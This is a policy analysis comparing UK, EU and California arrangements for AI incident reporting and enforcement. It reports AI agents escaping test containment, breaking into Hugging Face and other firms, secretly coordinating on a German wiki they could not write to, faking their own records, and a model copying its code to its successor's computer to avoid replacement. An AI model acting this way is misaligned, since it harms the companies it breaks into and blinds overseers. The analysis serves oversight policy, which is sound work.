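The UK has no general AI law. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, but the government has not yet introduced one. That month, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for the country's security. The bill would also have the government monitor "precursors", the resources used to build such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance because it had no government backing and private members' bills rarely become law.

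The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the one with government support. It updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and healthcare, and extends them to data centres, IT service providers and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The version ministers introduced in November 2025 requires covered organisations to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). A developer isn't covered merely because it trains a powerful model, and the institute doesn't receive the notifications.

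After the summer's incidents, ministers promised to do more. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's speech of 12 October contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents.

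Commentators have read that amendment in almost opposite ways. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. She argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier to an energy company that used its model. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, argues in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, the minister said he might need to send her one in writing.

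Both could be right if the clause gives ministers wide powers that they can use only after a narrow kind of event. The details will come in secondary legislation after a consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation four days later. Developers might therefore not yet have a British reporting duty.

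Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for the institute, but later accounts of the bill don't mention such powers. The argument for them is that in September the institute lost access to a model and could only write a letter about it. Smith argues against them because Britain depends on foreign models. She cites GovAI research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. A British statute also wouldn't have settled September's dispute, because the White House had asked the companies not to share. A duty to tell the institute about a dangerous capability would burden a developer less than a compulsory test and needn't delay a release, though an American company could still receive contradictory instructions.

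### How well it could use a notice

The institute would understand a notice better than almost any other office. Its staff routinely run agents with their filters off and have published research on how models cheat in tests. They have also learned from their own mistake that an ambiguous instruction can cause problems.

The institute's staff could also check much of a notice. If they had the model, they could repeat the developer's tests and add their own. The computing for an investigation like the one at OpenAI in August would cost about 0.5% of the institute's yearly budget. But the institute can't demand a model or the logs of what agents did, so it could check only what the developer allowed. The developer's own government might object too.

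The institute's ability to receive and sort notices is less developed. Its account of its work describes no channel for risk notices, and a developer without an existing relationship would have to work out whom to contact. In July, staff took about three days to discover a problem and then an hour to contain it. A notice sent to a staff member's personal inbox on a Saturday could wait just as long. The institute could improve cheaply by publishing a contact address and setting up a duty rota.

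The institute can pass a warning to the Prime Minister's office within the day, and it will tell a private company that needs to know, as it did with GitHub. It cannot stop a developer, and neither can anyone else in the British government unless the cyber bill gives ministers that power.

The institute also keeps good records. The estimate that doubling times had halved was possible only because staff had given successive models comparable tasks for more than two years. But the institute lacks information that developers do not send. It is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour like July's that it may have missed, and it cannot make developers audit theirs.

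## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers of the most advanced models are legally required to report serious incidents to it, whereas the American and British testing centres depend on developers' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the office has also been able to demand developers' documents, test their models, restrict sales in Europe and fine companies that break the rules. In its first four months with these powers it mostly sent questions. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she still lacked a full picture of the summer's incidents.

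### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) that pose systemic risk. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office could only deal with companies informally until its enforcement powers took effect a year later.

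The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition leaves out dangerous capabilities. If a company's tests show that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no incident to report. The Office learns about such findings in other ways. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, also give the Office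 a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. The notification contains little information about what the model can do, and the risk report may arrive months after the company's staff began using it.

The code also turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. The clock starts when a company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
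| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for the first report is probably longer for a death than for a hack because it can be hard to establish that a model contributed to a death, and because an intrusion may still be going on when the report arrives.

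*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines. Meta hasn't signed the code, so it must report without undue delay but hasn't accepted the fixed deadlines.

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025. Under the code, a full report covers:

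- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do
- the root cause, including any safeguards that failed
- related patterns the company has noticed, such as near-misses

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have named the models and dates fairly quickly, but finding the root cause would have taken much longer, as the August investigation showed. The last item might have been the most useful to an official, because an honest answer would have included the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, neither of which was likely to count as a serious incident by itself.

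### The powers, from questions to fines

Under Article 91, the Office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, model reports and any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. That could plausibly include logs of what a company's agents did, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can demand.

The Commission can make two kinds of information request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how they work for AI systems, the products built on models. A company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission can also make a more formal request by decision. It is less clear whether a model provider can safely ignore a simple request. Christoph reads Article 91 as letting the Commission fine providers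 that don't respond. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request is "finable on its own", as is blocking an evaluation.

If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, and can also request source code. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company explains its own tests and safeguards. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

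Article 93 lets the Office require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A company can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For example, a developer whose agents escaped during a test might promise to run all such tests without an internet connection. The Commission could then make that promise a legal obligation and close the matter.

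The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Act as adopted in 2024 applies the same higher limit to those refusals. The 7% limit often cited in news reports applies to banned uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.

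These powers are slower to use than the US export controls that took Mythos and Fable off the market in June. Christoph compares them with the Commission's powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining those powers, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The platforms still took compliance more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

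The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After it fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. Before enforcement of the AI Act began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

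Before the Office had legal powers to enforce its requests, the EU asked Anthropic for months to share its Mythos model. The company agreed in June, but US export controls delayed the testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An unnamed EU official admitted that the problem could recur. Since August the Office has been able to fine a company for refusing access. But if the US government forbids the company to share a model, a European fine won't change that, and the company might decide it is safest not to sell the model in Europe at all.

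### Staff and outside experts

The Office opened in 2024. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The AP reported in July 2026 that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but an Agence France-Presse story in The New Indian Express that October still gave a total of about 125. That figure may be old, or the new staff may not have started work. If all 38 have arrived and few people have left, the total is probably around 160.

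Only some of the Office's staff would handle a risk notice. The Office has well over 100 responsibilities, from copyright to the labelling of AI-generated images. A law that took effect in July added more, such as supervising AI products built on a model from the same company. In May, Christoph called the unit that oversees models with systemic risk "small" and said the group of outside evaluators qualified to test frontier models was even smaller.

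Estimates of how many staff the Office needs vary, partly because they count different jobs. Former chairs of the groups that wrote the code of practice called for 100 people working on AI safety and 200 in all. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office is understaffed by any of these estimates.

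Pay explains part of the staff shortage. Transformer found job adverts offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The shortage is worse because staff have to be EU citizens. There is also political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although this is probably not a formal requirement. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay above normal civil service rates. At least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025.

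In autumn 2025 the Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, who was meant to guide its testing of models. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The Commission announced about 20 months later, in August 2026, that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

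Abate supports the testing and evaluation work, and the Office's staff can bring in outsiders to do it. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 specialists who advise the Office. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. Its August announcement doesn't name any contractor that runs evaluations.

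The panel helps the Office get advice from experts its hiring rules would exclude. Members keep their regular jobs and can come from outside the EU, with at most three from any country. The European Commission's list includes Yoshua Bengio of Canada, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and specialists from the United States, Britain and China. Another member, Hjalmar Wijk, went to OpenAI's offices in August to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Few people know better what to ask OpenAI for, though confidentiality terms may limit what he can tell the Office.

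The panel can also prompt the Office to act by issuing an alert about a systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert needs a simple majority of members and that the Commission can use it as grounds for requesting information, evaluating a model or requiring measures. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and most work in universities. They are well suited to designing a test or reading a technical report, but the Office can't count on them to answer an urgent notice on a weekend.

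### What the companies told the Office in July

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, officials said on 31 July (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). OpenAI went public a day after connecting the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well inside the code's five-day deadline. At the time, the Office could not yet fine companies for late notices.

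Anthropic's notice to the Office depended on the company's review of its own records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The models got in through weak passwords or systems that required no login.

The officials said in July that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". Their powers began two days later.

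### The requests of late August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. He reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information".

That title raises doubts about how binding the requests for information were. Mondaq calls such requests "legally binding" in general, but explains that companies don't have to answer simple requests about an AI system. Either way, a false answer would be risky. Every company replied, so whether they had to was never tested.

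The requests about transparency and copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, while those about safety went to the developers of some of the most advanced models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said the safety requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These requests also covered how companies use external evaluators and monitor models after release.

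These are sensible questions for a first round, and the answers would let the Office compare companies. But because the questions concern general practices, an official would learn from OpenAI's replies how the company is supposed to contain its agents, though not necessarily how often the agents had escaped.

### Agents on a German wiki

The gap became clearer in early September. Four researchers had found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had turned DseWiki, a site where German software developers share notes, into a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July. The agents stored results and left hints for later agents. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that they had permission to read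 the site but not to write on it.

The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. The following Monday, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but wouldn't say when it had arrived. The reporting system worked if OpenAI reported the wiki incident in July. But if the report came after the publication, outsiders detected the incident, and the Office learned about an event on a European website two months after it ended.

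Virkkunen's later remarks make the second possibility hard to dismiss, though she didn't name the wiki. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Office had sometimes learned of cases from the press and that the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if it has a duty to report.

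### Has the Office opened an investigation?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was "investigating OpenAI and Anthropic". Constantin, summarising the story for The Next Web, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. The Next Web had not independently verified this.

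The Commission has since confirmed the requests, but not a formal investigation. On the day of the Euronews story, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August letters cover the same subjects, so Euronews may well have been describing those requests. On 9 November she said that the first steps were always requests for information and that opening investigations was "also possible", which suggests the Office had not yet opened one. The word "investigation" had already caused confusion in September, when The Brussels Times reported one into the wiki incident but quoted a spokesman who said only that the Commission was monitoring the situation.

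On Friday 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more pointed round of questions about the incidents themselves. It asked how many had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Virkkunen called a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, and members of the Scientific Panel then contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, states that the Office asked for "all instances in which models breached containment". A company that answers honestly has to include minor escapes, so this wording avoids a weakness of Article 55, which leaves each company to decide whether an event was serious enough to report.

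The letters came more than three months after OpenAI first told the Commission about Hugging Face, and they went to only two companies. At the October meeting, Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

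Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said on 30 November that the Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it relied on the Euronews story. As of late November, the Commission had not announced a breach of the Act or a penalty.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

OpenAI reported the attack to the Office, but the law may not have required it to. Fischer and Presta argue that the attack doesn't clearly fit any of the four outcomes in the Act's definition. It didn't kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. The agents took credentials and copied private code, but it would be hard to call that serious harm to property. A breach of fundamental rights would be easier to argue if the agents had opened people's personal data, because EU law treats data protection as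 a fundamental right.

The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code gives companies five days to report them. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court would start with the text of the Act, under which a hack counts only because of its consequences. OpenAI has signed the code, so reporting would be more consistent with its commitments. A company that hasn't signed would have a stronger argument for not reporting.

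Some lawmakers and the Commission also disagree about whether the Act covers tests at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules therefore leave Europeans "unprotected" in this phase. Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

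The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but this probably gives the Commission little support. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and the agent was supposed to stay inside.

The Commission's reading makes more practical sense, because otherwise a company could lose control of a model in a test and damage a European business without having to explain the incident to the Office. The lawmakers' reading is closer to the wording, but they object to the gap it leaves, so they would presumably welcome a court ruling against their own reading.

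The exemption covers activity before release, so it is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was behind only a few dozen of the agents, but OpenAI could hardly have reported their actions without describing the hundreds of others.

The date of the attack is a smaller problem because the reporting duty already applied in July, though the Commission couldn't yet impose fines for ignoring it.

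Until a court rules, a developer in the same position should probably report. The main drawback is that a candid report may bring further questions. A company that stays silent risks a fine if the Commission's reading prevails, and it would have to explain its silence after the press found out. The legal uncertainty matters more if the Commission tries to punish a company for not reporting, because it would have to defend a contested interpretation against a company with strong reasons to appeal.

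### How well it could use a notice

The Office is well prepared to receive a notice. The law names it as the recipient, and companies have a template. Those that signed the code have a deadline. The Office can also learn about incidents that companies don't report. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain through their own channel, and people who work with AI providers have had a secure whistleblower tool since November 2025. An engineer who disagreed with the decision to let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June could have used it that day.

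The deadlines rank incidents roughly by urgency, with damage to infrastructure first. But even the shortest deadline allows two days, and the main attack on Hugging Face lasted only three. The Office may learn of near-misses only as background in a report about something worse. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal system on 5 July would have had no obvious place in the code's categories.

Whether the Office could understand a notice would depend on who was available. It has recruited specialists from Google and the UK institute, and the panel includes people whose job is testing frontier models. But the staff have many other duties, and the panel had held only two regular meetings by late November. The questions that panel members helped write were better than the August ones, but took about four weeks to send after the special meeting.

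The EU AI Office has more legal power to check a company's account than any other office in this comparison. In the Hugging Face case, it could demand the agents' logs and perhaps the research model, although OpenAI might argue that the research exemption covers a model it never released. The Office would then need enough staff to review the material. If it opened inquiries at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, each as thorough as the August one, it would probably have to hire outside evaluators.

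The Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer itself, so the Office doesn't have to persuade another agency to act. The Office also works with national authorities, which could contact a victim in their own country. The August announcement describes several ways to send information to the Office, but not how the Office would warn a company under attack. It is not clear whether anyone in Brussels or Berlin contacted the people who run DseWiki before the researchers published their findings.

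The AI Office's records could become the most complete of any government's, because companies have to follow up their first reports and the Office has asked several leading developers the same safety questions. If OpenAI and Anthropic answer the November letters fully, the Office will have a list of every known escape by their models.

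## California's Office of Emergency Services

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that leads the state's response to major disasters. Cal OES gives developers a secure online portal for filing reports and works closely with federal cybersecurity agencies and the FBI. But SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that officials decided the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify. The governor's budget also proposed only two posts for the work.

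### Why an emergency agency gets the reports

On 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed the bill, lawmakers amended it to send incident reports to Cal OES. Earlier versions sent them to the Attorney General, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still quotes a statement from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, describing that arrangement.

The most likely reason lawmakers chose Cal OES to receive the reports is that it houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the central hub for the state government's cybersecurity work. Cal-CSIC staff already exchange information about computer break-ins with federal agencies and private companies, and hacking was one of the AI dangers that worried lawmakers most. The choice also separates the officials who read a report from the lawyers who can sue the company that sent it, which may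 make developers more candid. A cybersecurity center is a less obvious place to send a report about a pathogen, or about a model that deceives the people who train it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event, all involving a frontier model:

| Event | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or copies them out | The event results in death or bodily injury |
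| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of the model | The loss of control causes death or bodily injury |
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to draw it out |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

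- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Some risks don't count, including those from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere and those from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

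If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured as a result, the law requires the developer to report it. People often describe the law as if nothing were reportable until 50 people are hurt, but that figure belongs to the definition of catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53's rule on stolen weights, a developer has to report a theft to Cal OES only if someone is hurt, however capable the model is. The amendments of September 2025 limited several categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage, but this doesn't extend the duty to report.

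The exclusion for tests applies only to deception. The committee's analysis describes an experiment in which a model that researchers planned to replace inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. The company wouldn't have to report this if the researchers designed the experiment to test for such behaviour, but if a model did the same during ordinary work, the company would have to consider whether the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

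### Deadlines

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and it can amend the report as it learns more. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

Developers don't have to send urgent warnings to Cal OES first. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, law enforcement can respond "swiftly and effectively in ways OES may not". A developer that learns its model has helped someone make a bioweapon would therefore call the police first and still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days. SB 53 doesn't require the police to pass the warning on to Cal OES in the meantime.

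The reporting duty covers every company that has trained, or started to train, a model above California's training threshold. But the penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that hid an incident would be breaking the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

### Summaries of internal use

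Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these risk assessments. The September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, which Cal OES may show only to staff with a specific need to know. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank about its weaknesses, but outsiders can't judge whether the summaries are any good.

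The summaries could be more useful than the incident reports because they don't depend on somebody getting hurt. A candid summary from OpenAI at the end of June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, could have mentioned its models' unauthorised message boards. But SB 53 doesn't set out what a summary must contain, so a company could comply with a few reassuring paragraphs.

A developer on the standard schedule should have sent about three summaries by the end of September 2026. Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told lawmakers in August that the agency "can receive" them, but he didn't say that any had arrived.

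### The portal

Cal-CSIC runs the portal. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a link and a QR code and offers confidential filing of both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Unlike CAISI and the UK institute, Cal OES has given developers an obvious place to send a notice.

Under the statute, an incident report must include:

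- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

A developer could fill that in within an hour. The short form suits a first report, because a company shouldn't have to write at length during an emergency. But unlike the EU's code of practice, the law doesn't require a fuller report later, so an official who wants to know which safeguards were off or how many agents were involved has to ask.

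Members of the public can report incidents too. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could have used the portal, although they would have had to explain how the event met the definition of an incident. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The law sets no deadline for reviewing either kind.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Cal OES isn't on that list. Other state whistleblower law may protect an engineer who files through the Cal OES portal, but reporting to the Attorney General is safer.

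### Two posts

In January 2026 the governor's budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up and run the SB 53 reporting system. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), dated 5 March, recommends leaving the request open for a later decision. The Legislature hadn't seen this cost when it passed the bill, because the estimates were made before the late amendments and left Cal OES out.

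Those estimates covered the Department of Justice, which had expected to receive the reports. It wanted eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, and about $2 million a year. The Office of Emergency Services, which now reads the reports, asked for a quarter as many staff. The two requests are not fully comparable, because some of the department's money was for enforcement, which it still has to do.

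Cal OES as a whole has 1,914 posts and a proposed budget of $3 billion, most of it for grants and disaster funding. The budget request included three posts to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. It also included what appear to be temporary allocations of $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second for a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. Snow said in August that his staff were still working on the guide.

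The request doesn't describe either SB 53 post as a job for an AI specialist, but Cal-CSIC has staff who understand cyberattacks. On the day of the August hearing, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a Cal-CSIC programme that would use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the state's security operations centre had found 40 vulnerabilities in a short time with the company's standard models. Such experience would help staff understand how an AI agent breaks into a server, but would help them less in understanding why it faked its own records.

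### The hearing of 10 August

Two Assembly committees, one on cybersecurity and one on privacy and consumer protection, had already scheduled a joint hearing when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins. The hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), is the fullest public account of how Cal OES handled its first big test.

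Snow pointed out that no attacker had directed the summer's intrusions and that they had harmed businesses that were unaware of it. He acknowledged that the state's information came from voluntary public disclosures, not legally required reports.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Without saying yes or no, Snow answered that his staff were working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold". His answer most likely means that neither company had filed an incident report about the summer's events, though others may have used the portal.

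Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", which she called the primary problem. Her remark doesn't show that companies were ignoring the law, since a company with no qualifying incident has nothing to report. But the public can't distinguish that company from one that hid an incident, and even the chair of the responsible committee couldn't get a clear answer. Cal OES could have partly answered the question without breaking confidentiality by disclosing how many reports and summaries it had received.

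She also argued that the definition left "gaping holes", because a serious cyberattack might do far less than $1 billion in damage. When she asked whether the current rules gave the state enough information, Snow said officials were still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature on any needed changes. Bauer-Kahan replied that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

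Snow also testified that Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents, more than half a year after the law took effect, and planned more briefings. It was still writing procedures for deciding how to respond to a report and which agencies to involve.

### Did the Hugging Face attack meet the threshold?

Cal OES had good grounds for its position on three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody reported a death or an injury, and nothing in the public accounts suggests damage close to $1 billion. The agents' conduct matched other parts of the law's description of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm did not reach the required scale.

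The rule on deception is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require any harm. It excludes tests designed to draw out deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test measured how well models could attack software. Agents that faked entries in their own records during that test were arguably deceiving OpenAI outside the exclusion. KQED reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is a broader exclusion than the law's wording supports.

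OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably point out that the fakes investigators found were small, and that the law also requires the behaviour to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. But the agents had been coordinating in secret, and some had learned to tamper with the evidence, so a court could rule either way.

Cal OES's answer looks premature. Snow gave it on 10 August, at the same hearing where John Lindsay of OpenAI said he couldn't yet offer a legal classification because the company was still finishing its investigation. The outside investigators learned about the faked records five days later. If the attack was reportable from the day OpenAI connected it to its own agents, the 15-day reporting period ended on 4 August. Neither Snow's answer nor Bauer-Kahan's summary of the thresholds mentioned the rule on deception.

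A Cal OES spokesperson has since defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, and routine incidents, such as an employee clicking on a bad link, don't need to be reported. But it doesn't explain why a state wouldn't want to know about hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company by themselves.

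### What Wiener thinks

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He said he had worked with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that he didn't consider the work finished. By September he was more critical of what California had given up. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it gave the state several ways to act.

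The Assembly committee's description of the older bill, SB 1047, lends some support to that. The bill would have created a state board for frontier models, required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and imposed penalties when a model caused theft or misappropriation of property. OpenAI's agents took credentials and copied private code, so the state would at least have had an argument for penalties.

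The audits might have mattered more than the penalties. A wider legal definition wouldn't by itself have corrected the misjudgement that OpenAI's staff made on 27 June. An auditor who had examined how the company contained its agents might have found the weakness earlier, although one who visited once a year could also have missed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Anthropic's experience gives his view some support. Guru told the August hearing that one of the models involved in the company's incidents wasn't a frontier model, and she suggested that lawmakers reconsider the training threshold. But SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same limitation, since it only encourages developers to report incidents involving less capable models.

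### Who else has a job under SB 53

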